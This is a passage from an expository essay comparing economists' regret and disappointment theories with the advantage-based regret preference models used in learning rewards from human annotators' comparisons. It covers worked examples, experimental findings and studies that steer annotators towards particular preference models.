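In *A Theory of Disappointment*, Chauveau and Nalpas list other reference points that theorists have chosen: the best possible outcome, the gamble's other outcomes and the person's level of aspiration. They also supply axioms for Loomes and Sugden's version of the theory, which originally had none.

### The Allais pattern again

Consider again the choice between a sure 3 and a 0.8 chance of 4, which many people reverse when both probabilities are divided by four. The risky bet has a mean of 3.2. A win is 0.8 above the mean and a loss is 3.2 below it. Treating money as utility, the three models value the bet as follows:

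- Bell, with d − e = 0.5: 3.2 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 4 = 2.88
- Loomes and Sugden, with D(g) = 0.2g² for positive gaps: 3.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8² − 0.2 × 0.2 × 3.2² = 2.89
- Gul, with β = 0.5: 3.2 / (1 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 2.91

The parameters are illustrative. All three models put the bet just below the sure 3, which cannot disappoint anyone. The same parameters give these values for the other bets:

| | Mean | Bell | Loomes and Sugden | Gul |
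|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.8 chance of 4 | 3.2 | 2.88 | 2.89 | 2.91 |
| 0.25 chance of 3 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| 0.2 chance of 4 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 1.11 | 0.57 |

Once the probabilities shrink, both bets can disappoint, so neither has the advantage of certainty. All three models then predict a choice of the bet that pays 4, and so reproduce Allais's pattern. In Gul's model, this kind of behaviour always implies that β is positive.

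Regret theory predicts the switch only when the two shrunken bets are independent. The disappointment models predict it even when the bets share their winning tickets, because these models value each gamble on its own. For the same reason, they cannot produce a preference cycle, even for a person who is highly sensitive to disappointment, whereas regret theory with a curved φ implies cycles among some gambles.

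The models have odd implications of their own. In Bell's model, if d − e is 1.5, a free ticket with a 10% chance of 100 is worth 10 − 1.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 100 = −3.5, so the person would pay to refuse it and avoid getting their hopes up. Keeping d − e at 1 or below rules this out.

### Likely disappointment or large disappointment

Bell's and Gul's models value every gamble in the table below its mean, while Loomes and Sugden's values the two long shots above it, a difference that matters in experiments. The long shots are valued more highly because a rare win exceeds expectations by a lot, a frequent loss falls short by little, and the convex D gives the large gap disproportionate weight. When the probability of winning is one half, the gaps are equal and cancel. Bell's chapter describes someone who trades a coin toss that pays $2,000 or nothing for a sure $950. His model explains the trade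 if d − e is above 0.1, and Gul's does if β is above about 0.105. In Loomes and Sugden's model, the toss is worth the full $1,000 unless the person's ordinary utility for money is curved.

Chauveau and Nalpas use a variation on Allais's choice to argue against Gul. Dividing the probabilities by four is the same as giving the person a one-in-four chance of playing the original bet and nothing otherwise. Suppose that the person receives 4 otherwise, instead of nothing. The choice is then between

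- 4 with probability 0.75 and 3 with probability 0.25
- 4 with probability 0.95 and nothing with probability 0.05

Disappointment is five times as likely with the bet that pays at least 3, but much milder. With the parameters above, Gul's model values that bet at 3.67 and the other at 3.71, so the person chooses the bet that might pay nothing. Loomes and Sugden's model values them at 3.73 and 3.66, so the person chooses the bet that pays at least 3. Chauveau and Nalpas follow the economists Simon Grant and Atsushi Kajii in thinking this the more natural choice, but they offer it as an intuition and report no experiment.

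The models also disagree about mixtures. Gul's model implies *betweenness*, meaning that if two gambles are equally good, a coin toss between them is just as good as either. In Loomes and Sugden's model, the 0.8 chance of 4 is as good as a sure 2.89, but a coin toss between them is worth 2.93, because it changes what the person expects. Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho found systematic violations of betweenness in 1994, which count against Gul's model. However, when they allowed for random errors in people's choices, the model fitted their data about as well as prospect theory did. Pavlo Blavatskyy later found that such errors could explain most of the known violations.

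The shape of D also depends on the reference point. Laciana and Weber (2008), in *Correcting expected utility for comparisons between alternative outcomes*, measure disappointment against the best outcome the chosen option could have brought. They apply this definition to the choices Allais originally described, in which most people prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing, but also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Under this definition, the gamble disappoints even when it pays $1 million, because it could have paid $5 million. Explaining the choices then requires one large disappointment to hurt less than two smaller ones that add up to it, the reverse of Loomes and Sugden's assumption. Large regrets must still hurt disproportionately in Laciana and Weber's model.

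### Measuring aversion to disappointment

Gul's theory predicts that a person's β is the same for every gamble. *Eliciting Gul's theory of disappointment aversion by the tradeoff method* (Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt, 2007) tested this prediction with answers from two earlier studies. In one, 40 French economics students made choices about money, with gains and losses in separate questions. In the other, 51 Spanish economics students chose between medical treatments that would give them different numbers of years to live. Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt excluded two of the Spanish students, one of whom refused to make any trade-offs.

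Both studies began with the trade-off method, which gave each student a series of seven amounts, x₀ to x₆, equally spaced in utility. The questions about money then looked for the probability p at which a chance of the best amount, with the worst amount otherwise, was exactly as good as a sure amount from the middle of the series. Suppose that a student finds x₃ as good as a 0.6 chance of x₆. The utility of x₃ is halfway between the two ends, so the 0.6 chance counts for only 0.5. In Gul's model,

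β = (0.6 − 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.5

Each student answered five such questions, with a different sure amount in each. The questions about life-years instead fixed the probability of the better outcome at 0.10, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 0.90 and asked for a number of years. If Gul is right, the five answers should give the same β apart from random error. The table shows the percentage of students whose answer implied a positive β:

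| | Question 1 (good outcome least likely) | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Question 5 (good outcome most likely) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains | 37.5% | 57.5% | 75% | 90% | 97.5% |
| Losses | 5% | 22.5% | 40% | 52.5% | 72.5% |
| Life-years | 4.2% | 25.6% | 74.5% | 83.7% | 91.3% |

Most students seemed to welcome the risk of disappointment when success was unlikely and to dislike it when success was likely. The statistical tests rejected a constant β for gains, losses and life-years. They therefore also rejected expected utility, which requires β to be zero throughout. Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt find the pattern intuitive, since people who do not expect to win have little to be disappointed about.

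Bell's model fails for the same reason as Gul's. The sign of e − d determines whether a person likes or dislikes risk, and it does not change with the probability. Of the models that Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt considered, only Loomes and Sugden's implies that people become more averse to disappointment as success becomes more likely.

The fit is only approximate, though. Because D is symmetric, elation and disappointment cancel when the two outcomes are equally likely, so a 0.5 chance should count for exactly 0.5. Question 3 tests this prediction. Random error alone would make β positive in about half the students, but it was positive in about three quarters, both for gains and for life-years. A version in which disappointment is stronger than elation, as in Bell's model, and grows faster than the gap would be closer to the data. Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt caution that their method was not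 designed to measure Loomes and Sugden's model. They also tried letting β rise with the probability of success, which fitted the answers well for losses and life-years but less well for gains.

Prospect theory's weighting of probabilities would also produce these answers, without any role for disappointment, just as it could account for the measured regret function. The two original studies had collected the answers to measure this weighting.

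Earlier comparisons of Gul's model with its rivals had mixed results. John Hey and Chris Orme found in 1994 that it fitted their data poorly, with β positive for some people and negative for others. Andrea Morone and Ulrich Schmidt found in 2002 that it predicted the prices at which people would buy and sell gambles better than the other theories they compared.

### Telling disappointment from regret

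Someone who pays to avoid a gamble may fear disappointment, regret or both. Bell proposed measuring regret by what people would sacrifice to avoid it. In *Reply—Putting a Premium on Regret*, he recounts the economist Paul Anand's objection that this might also measure disappointment.

One way to separate them is to rearrange the tickets without changing either bet's probabilities, which matters for regret but not for disappointment. Allais's original choice allows the reverse:

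| | Tickets 1–10 | Tickets 11–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Risky | $5 million | $1 million | $0 |

If tickets 11–99 paid nothing in both rows instead of $1 million, the choice should stay the same under regret theory, because both options would still pay the same on those tickets. Under disappointment theory the choice may change, because the safe option would usually pay nothing and so would no longer protect anyone from disappointment.

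Loomes and Sugden (1987), in *Testing for Regret and Disappointment in Choice under Uncertainty*, ran an experiment designed to detect both effects and indicate which was more important. Most earlier evidence against expected utility came from experiments designed with that theory in mind, which did not test either alternative directly. But Loomes and Sugden ran their experiment six years before Starmer and Sugden identified event-splitting, which can look like regret. Few others followed up the experiment, and in 2000 Zeelenberg and colleagues still found virtually no research on how disappointment in particular affects decisions.

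### Working to meet an expectation

More recent experiments have looked at effort instead of gambles. In a 2011 study by Johannes Abeler and colleagues, participants counted zeros in tables of numbers for 20 cents per correct table and stopped whenever they liked. At the end, they had an equal chance of receiving what they had earned or a fixed sum, which was €3 for some and €7 for others.

Completing another table adds an expected 10 cents in either group, regardless of the fixed sum. But a participant who might receive €7 comes to expect something close to that, and will be disappointed to receive earnings of €4 instead. Participants with the higher fixed sum did work longer, stopping at earnings of about €9.20 on average, compared with about €7.40 in the other group. In each group, the most common place to stop was when earnings equaled the fixed sum.

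In a 2012 paper, David Gill and Victoria Prowse tested for disappointment in a competition. Two players, one after the other, had two minutes each to move as many on-screen sliders as they could to the middle of a scale. The second player knew the first player's score. Each additional slider raised a player's chance of winning a prize by one percentage point, however well the rival had done, so the rival's score should not have affected the second player's effort.

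In Bell's formula, the penalty for disappointment is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of winning, so it is largest when that chance is one half. Trying harder moves a player who is behind closer to one half, which raises the penalty, while it moves a player who is ahead further away. Someone averse to disappointment should therefore try a little less hard when the rival has done well, as the second players did.

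In 2016 a project that replicated 18 laboratory experiments in economics repeated the zero-counting experiment by Abeler and colleagues and found a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. In 2017 Uri Gneezy and colleagues varied participants' expectations more widely and found that effort did not change as the theory predicts. Expectations may affect effort, but probably less reliably than the original experiment suggested.

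### How the two emotions differ

Economists infer regret and disappointment from choices, while psychologists ask people about them. The clearest difference psychologists have found between the two emotions is that people report more regret and less disappointment when they are responsible for the outcome. Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec asked people about their biggest regrets, and fewer than 5% of these involved events beyond the person's control.

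Responsibility fits the economists' definitions well. A person controls which option they choose but not which state of the world occurs, so comparing options means comparing what they did with what they could have done. Zeelenberg et al. (1998) tested this link by having participants read about someone who suffers a bad outcome and then imagine how it could have been avoided. Participants who changed the person's actions reported more regret than disappointment, while those who changed aspects of the situation reported the reverse. The result held in a further study, in which 140 people read a different story and each rated only one of the two emotions.

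In another study, participants recalled an occasion when they had felt intense regret or intense disappointment and rated what they had experienced on a scale from 1 to 9. Some of the average ratings were:

| | Regret | Disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| Felt that they should have known better | 7.32 | 5.75 |
| Felt like kicking themselves | 7.11 | 5.16 |
| Felt like correcting their mistake | 6.80 | 4.89 |
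| Felt powerless | 5.84 | 7.08 |
| Felt like getting away from the situation | 5.47 | 6.16 |
| Thought about a lost opportunity | 5.81 | 6.01 |

Regret involves more self-blame and disappointment more helplessness, although the two have much in common. When researchers asked people to recall experiences of each, thoughts of a lost opportunity were about equally strong in both. Studies of this kind also partly measure what people take the words "regret" and "disappointment" to mean, because the researchers used those words to ask for the memories.

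Disappointment and regret also lead to different behaviour. In a study of dissatisfied customers by Zeelenberg and Rik Pieters, those who were disappointed with a service complained to the provider and told other people about it, while those who regretted their choice switched providers and tended to talk about it less. Zeelenberg and colleagues suggest that people who feel responsible for a bad choice prefer not to tell others about it.

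People can also protect themselves from the two emotions differently. They can avoid regret by not finding out how the rejected option turned out. To avoid disappointment, they can take fewer risks, try harder, or expect less. In an experiment by Wilco van Dijk and colleagues, psychology students took a test that supposedly predicted success as either a psychologist or a lawyer. They estimated their scores straight after the test and again just before learning the results. Their second estimates were lower only if the test supposedly predicted success as a psychologist, in which case a bad score would have hurt.

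The three models don't let people reduce their disappointment by lowering their expectations, because the reference point in each is determined by the gamble's payoffs and probabilities and the person's tastes. Bell's chapter mentions, however, that people who especially dislike disappointment may learn to be pessimistic. If they do, two people with the same aversion to disappointment could react quite differently to the same result, and someone who reacts calmly may simply have expected little.

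It is also unclear whether people separate regret from disappointment when they choose. *Regret in economic and psychological theories of choice* (2006) describes a study in which 50 students played lotteries for real money and rated how they expected to feel about each possible outcome. The ratings were reliable and predicted the students' choices modestly well. What the other lottery would have paid had some influence on the ratings, but they did not otherwise follow the economists' formulas closely. The paper suggests that people's reactions may be better described as broadly good or bad feelings than as precise mixtures of regret, disappointment and their opposites.

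## Where the two meanings of regret agree and where they part

Knox and colleagues compare an action with the best one available, while Loomes and Sugden compare an outcome with what the rejected option would have given. A small change to the corridor makes room for both comparisons. The robot stands in cell 3 and the floor ahead is wet. If it steps forward now, it reaches cell 2 with probability 0.9, but with probability 0.1 it slips and slides back to cell 8. It can also wait for one step. The floor then dries, whatever the robot did. Every step still has a reward of −1, including a step spent waiting. If the robot behaves optimally afterwards, its total rewards are:

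| | Robot would keep its footing (0.9) | Robot would slip (0.1) | Average (Q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step forward | −1 − 2 = −3 | −1 − 8 = −9 | −3.6 |
| Wait | −1 − 3 = −4 | −1 − 3 = −4 | −4 |

Stepping forward is better on average, so V* is −3.6. The optimal advantage is 0 for stepping forward and −0.4 for waiting.

### When regret theory gives the optimal advantage

The following derivation is original, but it uses only the two published definitions. Write G(a) for the total that action a brings in a given state of the world, meaning the reward for the step plus V* of the cell where the robot ends up. If we treat these totals as utilities, regret theory compares actions a and b by

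sum over states of the world of p × φ(G(a) − G(b))

Suppose that φ is linear, with φ(d) = d. The sum is then the average of G(a) minus the average of G(b), and the average of G(a) is Q*(s,a) by definition. Subtracting V*(s) from both values leaves their difference unchanged, so

sum of p × (G(a) − G(b)) = Q*(s,a) − Q*(s,b) = A*(s,a) − A*(s,b)

On the wet floor, stepping forward is ahead by 1 with probability 0.9 and behind by 5 with probability 0.1. The probability-weighted sum is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, which equals the difference between the advantages. A steeper line, φ(d) = kd, would multiply this sum by k, which only changes the scale of the reward.

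In the advantage-based model, the same 0.4 goes into the logistic rule, which gives a probability of 0.60 that an annotator prefers stepping forward. Someone who follows regret theory with a linear φ, and makes errors according to the logistic rule, would therefore choose exactly as Knox and colleagues' model predicts. But regret theory with a linear φ is equivalent to expected utility, so the two meanings of regret agree only when regret in the economists' sense has no effect on choice.

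With the illustrative curve φ(d) = d^1.5, the sum is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 11.2 = −0.2, so the person waits. The rare slide would leave them 5 worse off than waiting, and that large regret outweighs the frequent small gain.

The result depends on both actions starting from the same state. Suppose one robot steps forward from cell 10 of the dry corridor and another steps back from cell 3. Their Q* values are −10 and −5, so someone who treats the clips as two options prefers the second robot by 5. Their advantages are 0 and −2, so the advantage-based model scores the first robot higher by 2. Regret theory has no formula for comparing decisions made in different situations.

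For behaviour longer than one step, the agreement holds on average. *Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) restates a known result that links the values of any two policies through their advantages. When one policy is optimal, the result implies that the other's average advantage-based regret, summed over an episode, equals the amount by which its expected total falls short of V*. Ranking policies from the same starting state by average advantage-based regret therefore gives the same order as ranking them by expected total. This need not hold for a single episode, because chance affects which decisions the robot faces. A robot that slides to cell 8 has at least eight more steps to take, and so more opportunities to make a mistake.

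### The luck that the advantage-based model removes

Outcome-based regret contains both the quality of the decision and the luck that followed. Adding and subtracting Q* separates them. For one step,

V*(s) − [r + V*(s′)] = (V*(s) − Q*(s,a)) + (Q*(s,a) − [r + V*(s′)])

The first bracket on the right is advantage-based regret. The second is the amount by which the result fell short of the action's average result. On the wet floor, they come to:

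| Segment | Outcome-based regret | Decision: V* − Q* | Luck: Q* − result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps forward, keeps its footing | −0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Steps forward, slips | 5.4 | 0 | 5.4 |
| Waits | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

The luck term averages zero for every action, because Q* is the average result. Stepping forward, for example, gives 0.9 × (−0.6) + 0.1 × 5.4 = 0. The term is also a form of disappointment, because it measures the result against the mean of the option taken, which is the reference point in Bell's theory. It is positive for disappointment and negative for elation. It is also linear, so a shortfall of 5.4 counts nine times as much as an excess of 0.6. Knox and colleagues describe the term as the effect of chance and do not connect it with disappointment, but the connection follows from comparing their formula with Bell's. Their correction removes linear disappointment from outcome-based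 regret, which leaves advantage-based regret.

Pan and Schölkopf published a closely related split for learning from behaviour that a different policy produced. They treat nature as an imaginary second player, which picks the next state after each of the agent's actions according to fixed probabilities. Nature's moves then also have advantages, which average zero. The total reward of an episode is the value of the starting state, plus the agent's advantages (skill), plus nature's advantages (luck). Their formula works with any policy as the baseline. If the baseline is the optimal policy and there is no discounting, reversing the signs gives the split above, added up over the episode. Pan and Schölkopf use the average reward for each action, so luck enters only through the next state, whereas Knox and colleagues' correction also covers luck in the reward itself.

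Linear disappointment averages zero, so it has no effect on a choice made in advance. But it does affect the answers of annotators who see the result first, as they often do. Under the outcome-based formula, an annotator has a 0.99 probability of preferring a clip of the robot waiting to a clip of it slipping, but only a 0.27 probability of preferring the waiting clip to one of the robot keeping its footing. Under the advantage-based formula, the probability of preferring the waiting clip is 0.40 in both comparisons.

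Disappointment can also change the choice in advance if large disappointments count disproportionately. In Loomes and Sugden's disappointment theory with the earlier parameters, stepping forward is worth −4.12, less than the sure −4 from waiting. An agent following either regret theory or disappointment theory would therefore wait here, although the optimal action is to step forward. Under regret theory, the agent waits because the slide would compare badly with having waited, and under disappointment theory, because it would compare badly with what usually happens after a step forward.

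### Six points of comparison

The three notions differ in more than their treatment of luck:

| | Advantage-based regret | Regret theory | Disappointment theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Best available action | Outcome of the rejected option | Expected result of the chosen option |
| Timing | Settled when the robot acts | Felt after the outcome, foreseen before it | Felt after the outcome, foreseen before it |
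| Curvature | None | Possible | Possible |
| Preference cycles | Impossible | Possible if φ is curved | Impossible |
| Feedback | None needed | Rejected option's outcome | Chosen option's outcome |
| Responsibility | No role | Strengthens the feeling | Weakens the feeling |

The choice of benchmark does not affect the difference in regret between two actions if regret is proportional to the shortfall. Suppose a robot has three actions, worth 10, 6 and 5 for certain, and an annotator sees clips of the last two. Someone who had only those two options and took the 6 would have nothing to regret. The advantage-based regret of the same action is 4, even if the annotator never thought of the best action. The other clip has a regret of 5, so the two regrets differ by 1, the same as when we compare 6 with 5 directly. The benchmark does matter if large shortfalls count disproportionately. If we raise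 the two shortfalls to the power of 1.5, they become 8 and 11.2, which differ by 3.2, while the direct comparison still gives 1.

People feel regret after an outcome, but regret theory's formula describes a choice made beforehand and averages over both states of the world. When the robot slips, its advantage-based regret is 0, but in the economists' sense there is now a loss of 5 to regret. An annotator who imagines standing in front of the wet floor might use the formula's average, while one who reacts to the slip has only one state to consider. Both could be said to follow regret theory, but with a linear φ the first prefers stepping forward by 0.4 and the second prefers waiting by 5.

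The curvature of φ affects how mistakes add up. If one robot makes one mistake that lowers its expected return by 4, and another makes two that lower it by 2 each, both have an advantage-based regret of 4. An annotator who applied φ(d) = d^1.5 to each mistake would assign the first robot a total regret of 8 and the second about 5.7. This example extends regret theory, which applies φ to different states of the world rather than to successive steps, and the experiments leave it uncertain whether φ is convex.

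A learned reward has the least room to adapt when preferences form a cycle. Suppose that a robot can take three actions whose totals match the utilities of the earlier options X, Y and Z. The averages are equal, so the advantage-based model treats every pair as a toss-up, but the preferences of a person with a curved φ still form a cycle. Bleichrodt and colleagues suggest that such cycles may explain why nobody before them had found a practical way to measure regret theory, since assigning numbers to cyclic preferences looks contradictory. They avoided this problem by measuring the functions u and φ instead of giving each option a value, which a program that assigns one number to each segment cannot do.

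When the robot waits, the floor dries and nobody learns whether it would have slipped, so the outcome of the rejected action, which regret theory needs, is unknown. A second clip shows that outcome only if a simulator replays the same chance events with a different action. If the two clips come from separate runs, a slip in one doesn't show that the waiting robot would have slipped if it hadn't waited. When the chance events are the same and both clips start in the same state, the outcome-based formula makes the same comparison as regret theory with a linear φ. The slip has an outcome-based regret of 5.4 and waiting has 0.4, and the difference is the same 5 that a person would regret. The advantage-based model needs no feedback about outcomes, but it needs annotators who know what optimal behaviour looks like, and Assmus and colleagues question whether they do.

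The advantage-based formula does not account for responsibility. Reward-learning programs often make a robot act at random to explore. Suppose two robots wait in front of the wet floor, one because its policy selected that action and the other because it was exploring at random. Both have an advantage-based regret of 0.4. But annotators who know how each action came about could judge the two robots differently, even though the clips are identical, if they distinguish between choice and chance as the participants of Zeelenberg and colleagues did.

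### The winning lottery ticket

Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying 500. Buying it is worth −0.5 on average and not buying it is worth 0. The last row of the table gives the economists' comparison, the rejected option's payoff minus the person's own:

| | Buys and wins | Buys and loses | Does not buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage-based regret | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
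| Luck term | −499.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Outcome-based regret | −499 | 1 | 0 |
| Rejected option minus own result | −499 | 1 | 499 or −1 |

An annotator who follows the advantage-based model prefers the person who kept their money to the winner with probability 0.62, while one who follows the outcome-based model almost always prefers the winner.

For the buyer, outcome-based regret equals the economists' comparison, because the buyer rejected the best action, and the result of that action is certain. The two measures differ for the person who doesn't buy. Someone who always plays the same numbers and skips a week may see those numbers win, and would then have a regret of 499, even though skipping was a good decision. A person with no numbers in mind never finds out whether their ticket would have won.

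Under regret theory, the purchase need not be a mistake, even when judged before the draw. If money is utility and φ(d) = d^1.5, the possible win counts for 11.1 in favour of buying and the probable loss 1.0 against, so the person buys. Under the advantage-based model, the purchase is a mistake.

Pan and Schölkopf open their paper with another lottery story. Two people each buy a ticket with their favourite numbers, and only one of them wins a million dollars. Pan and Schölkopf attribute the difference to luck, because the two choices were equally good. If the choice is between sets of numbers, both players have an advantage-based regret of zero. But the loser's regret in the economists' sense is close to its maximum, because the loser could have picked the winner's numbers and knows what they would have paid.

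### Judge or chooser

In regret theory, the person who chooses also receives the outcome. An annotator instead judges the actions of a robot or a language model, whose mistakes usually don't harm the annotator. The annotator chooses only which segment to mark.

An annotator could regret marking the wrong segment, but is unlikely to find out what a different answer would have changed, because the reward is fitted to many answers together. This changes when developers check the answers. Coyne describes "gold-standard" labels, which designers supply to test annotators, and asks whether annotators who give too many unexpected answers should be removed. Annotators who expect such a check have a reason to regret an unexpected answer, but this regret would lead them to guess what the designers want. It has nothing to do with how far the robot fell short of its best action.

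Whether designers should want annotators' regret in the data depends on the annotators' role. Coyne distinguishes three roles but does not discuss regret, so applying them to regret is an inference. Annotators may *extend* the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, in which case the annotators' own regret is irrelevant. They may provide *evidence*. Regret can only distort evidence about a fact, such as whether a chatbot's answer is true, but if the evidence concerns what a community prefers, and people in that community dislike regret, then regret is part of what the designers are trying to learn. A representative group of annotators may also have the *authority* to decide how a system should behave, such as whether it should be able to produce a certain output. This role is the closest of the three to that of the chooser in regret theory, since the annotators decide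 something that may later affect them.

Annotators might also imagine themselves in the robot's place, or share the regret of whoever is responsible for it. Earlier studies had found that seeing another person's basic emotions activates some of the brain areas involved in feeling them. *Understanding Others' Regret* (Canessa, Motterlini and colleagues, 2009) used a gambling task and brain scans, and found a similar overlap for regret. This makes vicarious regret plausible, but it doesn't show that the feeling is strong enough to change a judgement. The participants were also watching a person, who could feel regret, rather than a simulated robot arm.

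Annotators may not need to feel regret themselves. Participants who read stories about investors and other unlucky characters could work out what each character would regret, and an annotator could reason about a robot's operator in the same way. Training may encourage this kind of reasoning. For example, Knox and colleagues had their annotators drive the simulated vehicle themselves before judging how it drove.

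Many of the principals in Loewenfeld's study rewarded agents for bets that had turned out lucky. This supports applying an outcome-by-outcome comparison to judges, but it counts against the advantage-based model, which predicts that the quality of the decision would determine the bonus. Unlike most annotators, the principals had a stake in the outcome, because they received the payoff.

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* defends its own formula by appealing to research on counterfactual thinking, the habit of comparing what happened with what might have happened. In its illustration, decision A pays more than decision B, but B would have turned out well under every plausible alternative, while A could have turned out badly. The paper holds that evaluators often prefer B. This example compares each decision with its own other possible results,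 which is the comparison in disappointment theory. Someone who simply preferred the decision with the better average could also choose B, without any thought of regret. Evidence that people think about alternatives therefore lends no particular support to a formula that compares an action with the optimal policy. (The paper also notes that its use of "regret" departs from a standard one in reinforcement learning, where the word means the shortfall that a learner accumulates over many episodes.)

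The best reason to doubt that economists' regret carries over to annotators is that it depends heavily on responsibility, and annotators aren't responsible for what the robot does. *Decision-Making Dysfunctions of Counterfactuals in Depression*, a review of brain studies, describes an experiment that varied how responsible participants were for an outcome. The amygdala, a region involved in emotion, responded more strongly to regrettable outcomes when participants had more responsibility.

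This objection does not apply to the advantage-based model in its original form, because Knox and colleagues do not assume that annotators feel regret. An annotator may prefer the better decision just because they want the robot to do its job well. It does apply to arguments that use the psychology of regret to justify the formula, and to any attempt to replace the formula's straight line with the economists' φ.

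If an annotator feels anything when watching a robot slip, it is probably disappointment rather than regret. In a study that Zeelenberg and colleagues review, people who recalled an intense regret were more likely to see themselves as the cause and to think they could have done something about it. Those who recalled a disappointment were more likely to describe an unexpected event beyond anyone's control. Other research links other people's actions more closely to disappointment than to regret. Annotators are in much the same position as customers let down by a service, who can be disappointed without having done anything wrong.

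An annotator's disappointment depends on what they expected the robot to do. One who knows that the robot will wait expects a total of −4 and gets it, so they have no reason to be disappointed. One who expected the robot to behave optimally expected −3.6 and is disappointed by the shortfall of 0.4, even though it comes entirely from the robot's decision. For such an annotator, disappointment includes the effects of both the decision and luck, and it equals V* minus the result, which is outcome-based regret.

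## What annotators' choices show

Annotators who watch a robot slip could judge its decision, the result, or the gap between the result and what they expected. Much of the evidence about which of these they judge comes from a simple driving game that Knox and colleagues built for their 2022 paper.

### The delivery game

The player steers a delivery van across a ten-by-ten grid. Each move subtracts 1 on an ordinary road and 2 on brick, a coin adds 1, and a roadblock subtracts 1. Reaching the destination adds 50 and hitting a sheep subtracts 50, and either ends the episode. The researchers recruited subjects on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, taught them these rewards as amounts of money, and let them practise driving. Each subject then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short segments. After discarding "can't tell" answers and removing people who failed a comprehension test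 or preferred hitting a sheep, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 subjects.

Because they knew the rewards, they could calculate the partial return and the regret of every segment and check which one predicted the answers better. They used the average cross-entropy loss on answers that they had held back, after fitting a single scale for the rewards. Raising e to the power of minus the loss gives the probability that a model typically assigned to the answer a subject really gave:

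| Preference model | Average loss | Typical probability of the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Regret | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Regret predicts annotators' choices better than partial return does, but neither predicts individual answers well. Some of the remaining loss may come from subjects' erratic choices, which no model could predict.

Knox and colleagues also looked at pairs of segments that all had the same difference in partial return. In these pairs, subjects still tended to prefer the segment in which the van's prospects improved more from start to finish, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. This supports the intuition from the example of the approaching and retreating robots in the corridor that people care where a segment leads.

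The regret model also did better at learning rewards. With about 180 preferences or more, both models led to near-optimal driving every time, but with sets of about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model succeeded more often. The researchers had also collected a second batch of pairs, in which one segment ends early, solely to help the partial-return model. Without that batch, the partial-return model led to worse driving than choosing moves at random.

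Nothing in the delivery game happens by chance, so we cannot tell from the 1,812 preferences whether annotators judge decisions or results, or whether the regret function φ is curved. Without chance, φ applies to a single difference between two segments. A convex φ would never change which segment an annotator prefers. It would make the annotator more decisive when the difference is large, but a different pattern of errors could have the same effect.

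The subjects had also learned exactly what everything was worth, and their instructions were to make as much money as possible, so they had a reason to look ahead to the destination. Annotators who compare a chatbot's replies have no exact values to work from and may not agree on the aim.

Other researchers have nevertheless relied on this result instead of recruiting new annotators. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulated human preferences with outcome-based regret, citing Knox and colleagues as the reason for avoiding partial return. Such results depend on annotators in the new task judging as the subjects in the van task did.

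A much smaller study also counts against partial return. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared animated segments with the total reward printed above each one. In one kind of comparison, most of them still preferred the segment with the lower total, because a segment that scores well can look clumsy or indirect. This doesn't show that they judged by regret, since a clumsy movement may not lose any reward.

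### Telling annotators how to judge

If the program assumes one preference model and annotators follow another, a developer can change the program or try to change the annotators. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) took the second approach in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They randomly assigned subjects to a control group or to a group that they steered towards partial return or regret.

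In the first experiment, 39 subjects saw each segment's partial return on the screen while comparing segments, 43 saw its regret, labeled "opportunity cost", and 42 saw neither. Nobody told the subjects to use the numbers. Developers could not use this method in practice, because they would already need to know the reward to calculate the numbers.

In the second experiment, each group of ten subjects learned to calculate either partial return or regret, worked through an example, and practised on pairs of segments with feedback. They also learned what to ignore. The partial-return group, for example, learned not to pick a path just because the van looked likely to earn more later. The regret group learned to compare the "biggest possible final score", which is the money earned so far plus the most the van could still earn. Because both segments in a pair started in the same cell, this was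 equivalent to comparing regret.

A third experiment repeated the training and then moved subjects to a different game, in which a spaceship travels to Earth under new rewards. The fourth changed only the question. Nine subjects answered "Which path do you prefer?", nine answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and nine answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The table gives the percentage of answers that agreed with each model when the researchers made no allowance for errors:

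| Intervention | Partial return, control | Partial return, steered | Regret, control | Regret, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on the screen | 48.6 | 75.3 | 55.9 | 75.8 |
| Training | 53.7 | 75.5 | 68.8 | 75.4 |
| Training, then a new game | 60.0 | 86.3 | 72.9 | 72.6 |
| A different question | 54.8 | 65.2 | 69.9 | 68.7 |

Training annotators and showing them numbers both had large effects. Changing the question moved people towards partial return by about ten percentage points but did not move them towards regret. The percentages in the first row cannot be compared with the rest, because the researchers chose the pairs for that experiment partly to bring out disagreements between the models.

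In every control group, regret matched more of the answers than partial return did, by 7 to 15 points. This repeats the original finding with new subjects and, in one case, a new game, but it doesn't show that annotators use the best available action as their benchmark. Henrik Marklund and Benjamin Van Roy have proposed that annotators add the rewards in a segment to the value they anticipate from its final state. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) calls this sum the bootstrapped return. If annotators anticipate optimal behaviour after the segment ends, this model and outcome-based regret predict the same preference between two segments with the same start.

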